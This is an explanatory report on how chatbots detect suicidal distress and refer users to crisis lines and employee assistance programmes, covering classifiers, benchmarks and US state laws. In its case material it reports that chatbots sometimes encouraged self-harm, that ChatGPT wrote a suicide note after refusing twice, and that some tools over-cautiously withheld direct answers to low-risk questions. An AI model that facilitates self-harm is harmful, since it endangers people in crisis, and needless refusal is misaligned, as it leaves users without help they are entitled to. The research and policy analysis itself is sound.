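# Referring distressed chatbot users to human helplines, and what referral does to the data

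## What a distress referral is and who receives it

A distress referral is a message from an AI chat tool to a user who seems to be in serious emotional trouble. It gives the details of a human service and urges the user to make contact. The service is usually a crisis line or, for people at work, an employee assistance programme. Workplace wellbeing apps, mental health chatbots and general assistants such as ChatGPT all make these referrals. The user may then call, put it off or carry on typing, and the chat record may not show which.

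### What can follow a disclosure

A distress disclosure is a user's own statement, in chat or in a questionnaire, that they are in serious emotional trouble. For example, an employee might tell the wellbeing chatbot her company pays for that she feels trapped and has been thinking about suicide. *Exploring the Impact of Digital Peer Support Services on Meeting Unmet Needs* (Nagra, Mines and Dana, 2025) quotes a real message that begins "I am feeling pretty suicidal and trapped". Someone new to a work-from-home job sent it to a group chat offered by an employee assistance programme.

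The chatbot may miss the disclosure, or respond with sympathy but no referral. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identified 69 messages in real conversations where users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases. That figure counts discouragement and referral together, so the share of users who received a referral may be lower. In 9.9% of cases, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The sample is small and comes from an unusual group of users, so these rates can't be generalized to all chatbot users.

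The chatbot may instead show a number to call, which is a referral. Recent models almost always do this when the disclosure is plain. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each opened with a statement of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intent to act. Every conversation produced a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply. The researchers counted any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the chat, including a friend, which is a looser definition than the one above. But 99.8% of the first referrals also named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, so the stricter definition would give nearly the same result.

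The scripted user then declined the referral up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through the most refusals, 9.94 on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 through the fewest, 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending it after a single refusal at least half the time. An employee who answers "no thanks" may therefore see the number only once. She may still get questions about her safety, since the Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply after a refusal, though they rarely recommended outside help. Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies add to their apps, so a workplace product built on one of these models could behave differently.

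The near-perfect first replies in this test are hard to reconcile with the 56.4% from real logs. The difference is probably partly due to the logs coming from earlier models. The scripted users also disclosed unmistakably at the start of a conversation, which real users often do not do.

Finally, a counsellor may call her back. This is a handoff, in which the tool or its staff make the connection, for example by live transfer or an arranged call-back. The employee agrees and leaves a phone number, and someone else takes the next step, whereas after a referral she has to take every further step herself. "Escalation" means any move from the chat tool towards human help, so it covers both. A company that reports a count of "escalations" could therefore be counting phone numbers shown on a screen or conversations with a counsellor.

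### Crisis lines and employee assistance programmes

A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained people help callers through a suicidal or emotional crisis. The main one in the United States is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. It is free, confidential and open at all hours, and it also takes calls from people worried about someone else, as Oconto County, Wisconsin, explains in its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Information*. According to 988 Lifeline's *What to expect*, a person who texts the number receives a choice of services, accepts the terms by replying "Next", gets a brief survey, and waits. A counsellor then introduces themselves, asks whether the person is safe, listens, and may suggest other resources.

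An employee assistance programme (EAP) is a confidential service that an employer pays for and an outside firm usually runs. The US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, defines it in *Employee Assistance Program (EAP)* as a voluntary, work-based programme that offers free assessments, short-term counselling, referrals and follow-up.

A crisis line can listen and suggest where to turn, but an EAP can also provide a course of counselling and work on the cause of the trouble. Under the US Department of Justice's *HR Order DOJ 1200.4*, licensed clinicians typically see an employee for six to eight sessions of 50 minutes to an hour. They keep a case record that notes whether the client was helped, and they must refer anyone who needs long-term care to a service that provides it. OPM's *Employee Assistance Programs* lists other services that every federal programme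 should have, including legal and financial advice, help with finding care for children or elderly relatives, and mediation of conflicts at work. An EAP can therefore help address debt or problems with a manager when these lie behind an employee's despair.

Anyone can contact a crisis line at night, but EAPs have eligibility rules and varying hours. The Department of Justice extends its programme to employees, their spouses or partners, and their dependent children under eighteen. OPM says that counselling should be available around the clock, while the Department of Justice lets each of its component agencies decide whether to offer emergency help after hours. After-hours access matters because much of the demand seems to come then. Nagra and colleagues found that 432 of the 587 chats (73.6%) on the peer-support service they studied took place outside business hours. Two of the three researchers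 work for the company that runs the service, but a count of chats by time of day would be hard to bias.

EAPs and crisis lines also differ in privacy. Staff of a Department of Justice EAP may not confirm or deny that someone is a client unless the client has signed a release. The exceptions include suspected child, elder or domestic abuse, an imminent crime that threatens life, and a medical emergency. Employees who want to attend during working hours without using leave must also agree to let the EAP confirm the visit to a supervisor. A person who fears that their employer will find out may well prefer a service with no connection to work. For someone in acute danger, the crisis line provides immediate help, and the EAP can follow up over the next few weeks.

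### Three kinds of chat tool

Which of these services a tool can offer depends largely on who bought it and why.

Some employers buy a wellbeing app for their staff as a benefit. A prominent example is Wysa, a chatbot that leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *AI-Led Mental Health Support (Wysa) for Health Care Workers During COVID-19* describes how a national health care group gave its staff paid licences for the app and followed their use from July 2020 to June 2022. Because the vendor has a contract with the employer, it can build the company's employee assistance programme (EAP) into the app. According to eMHIC's *Wysa*, a profile from an international network for digital mental health, the app guides people to human coaching, the EAP and national crisis lines. Wysa's *Employee Mental Health Risk Mitigation Explainer 1* (2023) lists three triggers for human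 crisis support in the workplace version: detection by the AI during a conversation, clinical screenings and daily mood scores, and the user pressing an SOS button.

People choose a dedicated mental health chatbot themselves because they want help with how they feel. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Woebot, which delivered cognitive behavioural therapy content, and Therabot, a generative model that experts fine-tuned for treatment. Wysa's consumer version is also in this group, so the same software can fall into either group depending on who pays. According to *Exploring the Role of App Features in Providing Continuity of Care*, that version is anonymous and signposts users who express suicidal thoughts to helplines. Anonymity makes disclosure easier, but nobody can call users back unless they give a phone number. A clinical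 purpose does not guarantee safety. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated Wysa an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers in *AI Mental Health Apps*, after tests in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the remaining kind. People can use one without deciding to seek help, and a disclosure can begin in a tool they already use for writing or everyday questions, as Varadarajan and colleagues note. The company behind the assistant usually has no tie to the user's employer, so referrals go to public services. ChatGPT directs people to 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an online directory elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. In Claude, a classifier (a small AI model that scans conversations) can trigger a banner listing local helplines.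 A partner organisation supplies the listings for more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, the classifier also reacts to fictional scenarios about suicide. A record of the banner therefore doesn't prove that the user disclosed distress.

Apps in the first two groups often use short clinical questionnaires alongside the chat. Three are especially common:

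- The PHQ-2 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has felt low or lost interest in things, and a score of 3 or more out of 6 usually leads to a fuller questionnaire.
- The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression on a scale from 0 to 27, and its last question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.
- The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21.

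Only the PHQ-9 includes a question about suicidal thoughts, so a tool that relies on the other two can detect them only if the user raises the subject in chat. The operator has to set a threshold for escalation, which may be a score, an answer or a classifier output.

### How many people this concerns

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who turned to AI in a mental health crisis, cites an estimate of 800 million weekly users at the time, which would make 0.15% about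 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is more than a year old, but Varadarajan and colleagues still cited it in November 2026. Anthropic describes its classifier but doesn't say how often the banner appears.

Comparing OpenAI's percentage with those from other tools doesn't show which tool attracts more distress, in large part because the percentage depends on what is counted. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The share that qualified was 0.21% when they required a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation in which mental health came up.

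The time window matters as much. If ChatGPT's user base stayed fixed for a year, a weekly rate of 0.15% would mean a yearly rate between 0.15%, if the same people were counted every week, and 7.8%, if they were different people every week. Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises* gives a yearly rate of 5.2% of users, which is within that range, so the two figures don't show which tool has more crises per user. Surveys measure something different. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young people said they had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and presumably most of that advice had nothing to do with suicide.

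The classifier that McBain and colleagues built caught 87% of the conversations that human reviewers judged to be about mental health, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. That accuracy is respectable for a common topic, but for a rare one most of its flags would be wrong. Among 100,000 users of whom 150 had made a real disclosure, a classifier with the same error rates would find about 130 of those 150 and flag nearly 5,000 other people. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no error rate for its own system. It also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones, so even trends within a single company's figures need careful interpretation.

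### Two problems

One practical problem with referral is that the person may not reach help. The employee who sees a phone number still has to decide to use it, when making any decision may be hard, and then get through the steps between dialling or texting and talking to someone.

The other is knowing what the remaining data represent. Researchers and vendors judge these tools partly by engagement, measured in sessions, messages, weeks of use or return visits. If the employee calls the crisis line, finds a counsellor and never opens the app again, her usage record may look just like that of someone who got bored. If many of the most distressed users leave this way, those who stay will look healthier on average even if nobody's mood has changed. This is a form of selection bias, an error that arises when the people in the data differ systematically from the people the question is about. Analysts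 can introduce the same bias through the people they exclude. Nagra and colleagues reported that adding peer support to an EAP cut counselling by about two sessions per person, but they left out anyone who went beyond the five authorised sessions because they thought those people might have significantly different needs. Their result does not cover the clients who needed the most counselling.

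## Why severe distress is passed to a person

A referral may fail to reach help and may also distort the usage data, so there has to be a good reason for making one. The usual reason is a safety argument that runs roughly as follows:

- A chat tool cannot examine the person, check on them later, send help or bear professional responsibility.
- A trained human can do at least some of these things.
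- In a suicidal crisis, delay may be fatal.
- The tool should therefore pass the person to a human, and do so at once.

### How well the premises hold

Examining someone in this setting mostly means asking questions. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside says she would start by asking what the person's suicidal thoughts have been like today, when the first one came, and what happened just before it. A chatbot can ask the same things, and the Claude models that Nepal and colleagues tested did keep asking about safety. Neither a text chatbot nor a counsellor who answers texts can hear a voice or see a face, so the human advantage over text is mostly training and judgement, and these vary. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a study of 1,431 calls to an American hotline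 network in 2003 and 2004, in which the helpers did not ask 50.5% of the callers about suicidal thoughts.

An app can message someone the next morning to check on them, but it can do little more if they don't reply, whereas a counsellor can keep phoning. Employee assistance programmes (EAPs) include follow-up by definition, and some centres in the US crisis line network also phone suicidal callers back.

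The claim that a chat tool can't send help is less true than it was. In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature, Trusted Contact, to ChatGPT. A user names a contact, who has to accept the role. If the system later detects talk of suicide or self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the conversation. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message with no chat details. This still depends on human reviewers, and the contact can't replace an emergency service. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a user can bypass the feature by opening another account. A crisis line can ask local first responders to check on a caller in imminent danger, though it may fail to do so. In the study of 1,431 calls, the researchers twice had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

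Licensed clinicians have a legal duty to act when a client talks of hurting themselves, and AI platforms hold no licence, the lawyer Dan Gerl points out in Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple* (2025). But many crisis line workers are volunteers. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Canadian study of 1,206 calls found no significant difference in outcomes between volunteers and paid staff. A licence doesn't seem necessary for a call to help, but it does make someone answerable for what happens, and new state laws have begun to place some of that responsibility on chatbot companies.

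The premise about delay is the hardest to test, because nobody can ethically make suicidal callers wait to see what happens. It is also true of only some people who disclose, and the tool can't reliably tell which. The argument is therefore that giving someone a phone number they don't need does little harm, while failing to give one to someone who needs it could lead to a death. That reasoning is sound as long as giving the number really does little harm, which would not be so if the prospect of referral stopped people from disclosing.

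### Whether crisis lines help

Referring distressed users to a helpline assumes that the person who answers can help them. Hoffberg and colleagues searched for every evaluation of a crisis line published between 1990 and May 2018, and found 33 studies. They rated about 80% of these at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. Three studies covered online chat and none covered text messaging. This gap matters because someone who has been typing to a chatbot may well prefer to keep typing.

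About half of the studies measured outcomes during the call or at its end, often by rating the caller at the start and finish, with no comparison group. In one, two raters listened to 100 taped calls to an Australian children's helpline and found that suicidal thoughts had eased and mental state had improved by the end, although 14% of callers were still suicidal. Such a study can't show how much of the improvement was due to the counsellor. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later without help. Many of the studies also left out the callers at highest risk, who are the main concern of the safety argument.

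Only two of the 33 were randomised trials. In the stronger one, counsellors at the US national crisis line's centres took a suicide intervention course at staggered times, and silent monitors rated 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Callers who reached a counsellor with the training had 1.74 times the odds of becoming less suicidal during the call, and 1.35 times the odds of becoming more hopeful. This is good evidence that what the counsellor does affects callers. It can't show how callers fare compared with people who never call, because everyone in the trial had called.

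Newer research has similar findings and much the same gap. Spahn and colleagues searched for studies published up to September 2025 and included 24, of which nine evaluated phone lines and seven text-based services. Suicidal thoughts and distress fell consistently except in a moderated peer forum in the Netherlands, where 35% of surveyed users felt better and 12% felt worse. The largest phone study covered 63,696 callers in Taiwan but had no comparison group. Spahn and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, so their more favourable summary doesn't overturn the 2020 conclusion.

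Their three phone studies of the American national line also predate 2022, when the line, then called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, became 988. The service may have changed since those studies.

There is less evidence about suicidal behaviour after the call. Some older studies followed callers for up to four years, but Hoffberg and colleagues marked down studies of later outcomes for losing participants. One Lifeline study looked at 550 suicidal callers whom the centres had phoned back, and 79% of those interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. That figure leaves out callers who had died or dropped out of contact, and no one can observe what the same callers would have done without the follow-up.

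There is therefore fairly good evidence that callers are in a better state at the end of a crisis call than at the start, but weak evidence that calling prevents later suicide attempts. The short-term improvement still matters a lot for the safety argument, which is mainly about getting someone through immediate danger.

### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington. In late 2024, as her anxiety worsened, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and began seeing a local therapist. She was also using ChatGPT, mostly for things like recipes and job applications. Sometimes she used a prompt shared on Reddit to make it act as a therapist called "Harry". She told it about suicidal thoughts that she had hidden from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her family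 learned of the conversations months later, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the log of nearly 1,800 pages.

The log shows that ChatGPT referred Rottenberg to professionals, although Scripps News reported that her prompt told it not to and that it appeared to comply. When she disclosed her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a long list of suggestions, including seeing a therapist, consulting a psychiatrist and dialling 988, but nobody knows whether she called.

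The case shows how limited a referral may be, but it can't show what happens when there is none. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as "a lot of bullet points", and she says the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought that Rottenberg's reluctance to tell her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why", but the conversation carried on without one. ChatGPT wrote a suicide note for Rottenberg after refusing twice.

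It is also unclear whether a human would have saved her. Her therapist had the responsibilities that come with a licence but did not know she was suicidal. According to Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. She does think that without it her daughter might have confided in someone, though she told Scripps News that the family can't know this. One death also can't show how often referrals fail, because people who get the same list, call 988 and recover don't make the news.

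Reiley and Wilcox both want more than a referral. Reiley told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that a stated plan should trigger an alert to the authorities. Wilcox would like a trained 988 counsellor to be able to join the chat.

### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly chosen referral. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors, although its crisis rules protect adults too. The bill defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. A company may not operate one without a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include a notification referring users who express suicidal thoughts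 to a crisis service. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

It is debatable whether this covers ChatGPT. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit newsroom, reported that it does, while an analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products explicitly marketed as companions. The definition is based on what a system can do and does not mention marketing, which favours including ChatGPT.

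From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis notifications they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The office will publish data from the reports. The count will be hard to interpret because it won't show how many people received the notifications or whether any of them called, and a classifier that raises many false alarms will inflate it. The reports must not include any user identifiers, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from using the reports to trace what happened after a notification.

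New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Its definition is narrower. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (New York State Legislature, 2025) counts a system as an "AI companion" only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and refer the user to 988 or a similar service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund. The law contains no duty to report.

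Other states followed in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by midyear, though it names only eleven, and finds that all of them require crisis referral. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires annual filings and provides for damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon and Washington also require operators to post their reports online, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains.

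California went further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if that is safe, or offer the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or another crisis line, or both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators will have to alert parents, but under the text they can offer the crisis line connection instead. That connection comes close to a handoff, although the child still has to accept it.

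A separate California bill, AB 1988, would require chatbots to pause a chat after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours and direct the user to 988, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) reports that the bill had reached the state Senate by late May 2026.

### Whether employer tools are covered

Adam's Law exempts any organisation that offers a companion chatbot exclusively to its employees, contractors or other personnel for use in workplace settings. The exemption does not extend to SB 243, so it does not remove the basic duty to refer. An employer could also easily lose the exemption, because some employee assistance programmes cover employees' families, and an employer that opened its wellbeing app to employees' children would no longer be offering it exclusively to staff.

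SB 243 has its own exclusion for bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations and productivity. A workplace assistant that drafts reports is probably excluded, but a wellbeing chatbot that remembers an employee's troubles and asks how she has been sleeping probably isn't, so the duty to refer her would apply. The law defines the operator as whoever makes the platform available to the user, which could mean the vendor, the employer or both.

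New York's wording is harder to apply. It excludes systems that a business uses "solely for internal purposes or employee productivity", and it protects only people who use a companion for "personal use". An employer could argue that a staff benefit is an internal purpose, while an employee could reply that talking about her own despair is clearly personal use. Until a court or the attorney general decides, a cautious vendor would presumably include the referral, since it is easy to show.

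### Whom mandatory referral protects

One objection to mandatory referral is that it protects the provider more than the user. Displaying a phone number takes little effort and meets the most concrete part of a company's duty, but it leaves the person in crisis to do everything else. California will count notifications but not people helped, which gives companies a reason to show the helpline number freely and little reason to find out what happens next. Wilcox similarly complains that Trusted Contact puts the responsibility back on the user.

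The laws protect providers less than this suggests. The duties in SB 243 add to those under other laws, so an operator that shows the notification can still be sued on other grounds. New York requires reasonable efforts to address suicidal thoughts, and referral is only the minimum. A referral made out of self-interest can still help the person who sees it. In the real chat logs described earlier, chatbots often failed to point users to help, so a legal minimum could have reached some of those users.

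The objection is stronger as a criticism of what legislators chose to measure. If California also required operators to report how many users they connected to a crisis line, operators would have a reason to care whether anyone got through.

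## How a chat tool recognises severe distress

A law can require a chatbot to refer users who express suicidal thoughts, but the chatbot can only refer those whose distress it detects. Four triggers are common: fixed screening questions, a classifier run on the user's messages, the language model's own judgement, and a button the user presses. Each trigger misses different people, so products such as Wysa combine several.

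### Screening questions

With a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, the user ticks answers and the tool adds up the score. UCSF Cope, a support programme for staff at the University of California, San Francisco, also uses set questions. The operator can state the threshold exactly, and an auditor can later check whether the tool applied it.

Whether that threshold applies to the total or to a single answer affects who is flagged. If an employee ticks "several days" for the PHQ-9's last question, about suicidal thoughts, and "not at all" for the other eight, her total is 1 out of 27. A threshold on the total would miss her. A threshold on the last answer would catch her, but it would also flag people who had a passing suicidal thought ten days ago and now feel fine.

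Set questionnaires miss distress that begins between one questionnaire and the next. If a user fills one in on Monday and becomes suicidal on Thursday, the tool has no new answers to score. Questionnaires also miss people who skip them and people who hide their distress when answering.

### A classifier that reads free text

A classifier assigns the user's messages a label or a probability, and the tool escalates when the result passes a threshold. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. One model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. Its makers tuned it to miss as little as possible, so it raises many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards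 those that don't show risk. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

Ash's classifier runs separately from the chatbot, so each can catch cases the other misses. But the banner also sometimes appears when the chatbot has sensibly continued the conversation, for example when the user mentions a suicidal period from long ago.

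Classifiers learn from examples and tend to miss distress that doesn't resemble those examples. Many of the available examples come from places where people state their distress openly. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of crisis detection, uses Reddit posts, including some from forums dedicated to suicide and self-harm. An employee who types "I can't keep doing this" to a workplace chatbot could mean that she can't stay in her job or that she can't go on living, and the setting doesn't make clear which she means.

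Safety filters can also react to the wrong signal. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found that one commercially served model returned no text in 7.5% of its test conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's agitation built up, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide.

### The language model's own judgement

A chat model that has to recognise distress itself takes in the whole conversation, along with any instructions from the developer, and produces only the next reply. It may ask about the user's safety, name a crisis line or carry on as before. It gives no score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust and can only infer from the reply whether the model recognised the distress. The same message can also get different replies on different occasions.

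A chat tool's main advantage over a questionnaire is that it can use context, such as connecting "never mind, it doesn't matter" with something the employee said ten messages earlier. But models still do worse with hints than with plain statements. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a test in which five models answered 2,046 user messages from public mental health datasets, covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm and four other kinds of crisis. Several models responded reliably to explicit disclosures, but all of them handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. The test gave each model single messages with no history, so it probably understates what a model can pick up over a long conversation. It also used small or fast models, such as gpt-5-nano, rather than the strongest ones.

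### The SOS button and Wysa's confirmation step

With an SOS button, users report a crisis themselves, so the tool doesn't have to interpret their messages. In Wysa, users who press SOS can choose from options that include helplines, grounding exercises and safety planning. False alarms should be rare because the user decides when to press the button. But users won't press it if they have forgotten it is there, don't think their situation counts as an emergency or don't want help.

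Wysa also involves the user when its AI detects a possible risk in conversation, by asking them to confirm that they are having thoughts of self-harm or suicide. A "yes" takes them to the same SOS options. The user's answer replaces the check that a second model makes in Ash. Users know the answer better than any model does, so this step should remove most false alarms, but it can't distinguish a false alarm from a suicidal person who says "no".

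In Wysa's own figures for one year, 1,038 of 19,950 users (5.2%) had at least one crisis instance. The AI detected 82% of the instances, which users then confirmed, and users flagged the other 18% themselves. Of the 53,000 conversations, 2.8% centred on self-injury or suicide.

The 82% is the AI's share of the instances Wysa detected, not its sensitivity, which is the share of all people in crisis whom it finds. If each user had one instance, the AI found and confirmed about 851 people, and about 187 used the button. Suppose another 1,000 users were suicidal but neither triggered the AI nor pressed the button. The AI would then have found about 42% of those in crisis, but Wysa's published figures would be the same. The calculation also omits users who falsely answered "no". To estimate sensitivity, someone would have to check a random sample of the users whom Wysa did not flag.

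### Why most flags can be wrong

Sensitivity has a counterpart, specificity, which is the share of people not in severe distress whom the classifier correctly leaves alone. Even together they don't give the share of flags that are correct. That also depends on prevalence, the share of users who are in severe distress:

Share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

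A hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would be more accurate than the one McBain and colleagues built. The table shows its expected results for 100,000 users at OpenAI's prevalence of 0.15% and at Wysa's of 5.2%.

| | Prevalence 0.15% | Prevalence 5.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Users in severe distress | 150 | 5,200 |
| Correctly flagged | 135 | 4,680 |
| Missed | 15 | 520 |
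| Wrongly flagged | 999 | 948 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 83% |

The classifier makes nearly the same number of wrong flags in both cases, but the mental health app has far more severely distressed users to find. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that 83% of its flags are correct in that app, then put the same classifier in a general assistant and find that seven flags in eight are wrong.

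OpenAI's figure is weekly and Wysa's is yearly, so the table doesn't show how the two products compare. The share of people wrongly flagged also depends on the period. If the classifier assessed every user once a week and its mistakes were independent, about 41% of people who were never in distress would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. The real share would probably be lower, because the classifier would repeatedly flag the same people for the way they phrase things.

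### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more people. Suppose a higher threshold, at 0.15% prevalence, raises specificity to 99.9% and lowers sensitivity to 70%. Wrong flags fall from 999 to about 100, and about half of all flags are now correct. But the classifier misses 45 people instead of 15, so the operator avoids about 30 wrong flags for each additional person missed.

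Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens when the tool flags a user. If the tool only displays a helpline number, showing it unnecessarily to 30 people seems much better than failing to show it to one suicidal user, so the lower threshold is better. If a counsellor phones each flagged user, 30 unnecessary calls intrude on those users and take up time that other people need. A tool that does both could show the number at a low threshold and arrange the call only after a further check, such as Wysa's question.

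Human reviewers can check every flag for an app with 20,000 users, but not for the largest assistants. More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A detector with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about ten million of them each week.

Caution has drawbacks even when no staff are involved, because people with harmless questions may not get a direct answer. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had graded by risk, to Ash and three GPT-5 models, 100 times each. The GPT-5 models always gave a direct answer to the questions graded very low risk, while Ash did so only 5.25% of the time. Ash was also much less likely to answer the high-risk questions, which is the purpose of its caution.

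### Tests of recognition

A chatbot can fail to notice distress, or notice it and fail to point the user to help. VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test developed mainly at Spring Health, which sells mental health benefits to employers, scores these failures separately. The test uses descriptions of 100 imaginary users, 90 at some risk of suicide and ten at none. A language model plays each user in two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot under test. Another model then rates whether the chatbot detected potential risk, asked clarifying questions about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. Each rating is best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm. Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.

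The judging seems fairly reliable. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations from an earlier version that used ten imaginary users. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the model judge and the clinicians' consensus, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, so a check by outsiders would be useful. Under the scoring rules, failing to recognise risk counts as potentially very harmful, while flagging risk that isn't there counts only as suboptimal.

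VERA-MH is poorly suited to estimating how many flags would be wrong in ordinary use, because nine in ten of its users are at risk. At that rate, 99.9% of the hypothetical classifier's flags would be correct. The test also scores only the model's text, not banners or human follow-up, so an app that relies on a separate classifier could perform better than its score suggests.

The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Its August 2026 evaluation covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026, in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users in suicidal, psychotic or manic states. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Newer models almost never encouraged or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models. They had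 more trouble when the distress appeared within a task, such as a request for help with a story about suicide whose details matched the user's own life. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task" (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*). A reply can urge the user to seek support and also supply the farewell note they asked for, so counting only referrals would make it look safe.

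Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the models' programming interfaces, which most researchers test. Apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer. This makes it less likely that tests such as the one by Nepal and colleagues understate how safe the finished products are, although the comparison did not include workplace apps.

Mpathic, a Seattle company, built its test from 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score of the six models on suicide risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. Mpathic's co-founder Danielle Schlosser told Axios that almost all the models struggled with "more nuanced risk signals", but the company wrote in a press release carried by the broadcaster WBOC that they often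 recognised distress "even when risk was not stated directly". Both could be true if the models detect distress but misjudge its severity. The leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on improving their models, which gives it a reason both to find problems and to avoid offending its clients.

### Companion chatbots at two stages of a crisis

None of these tests focused on companion apps, the main target of the new state laws. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested Replika and three Character.AI personas alongside Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A language model played six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, each at two stages, having suicidal thoughts and planning suicide. It held ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot for each character and stage, 960 in total, all through the public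 apps.

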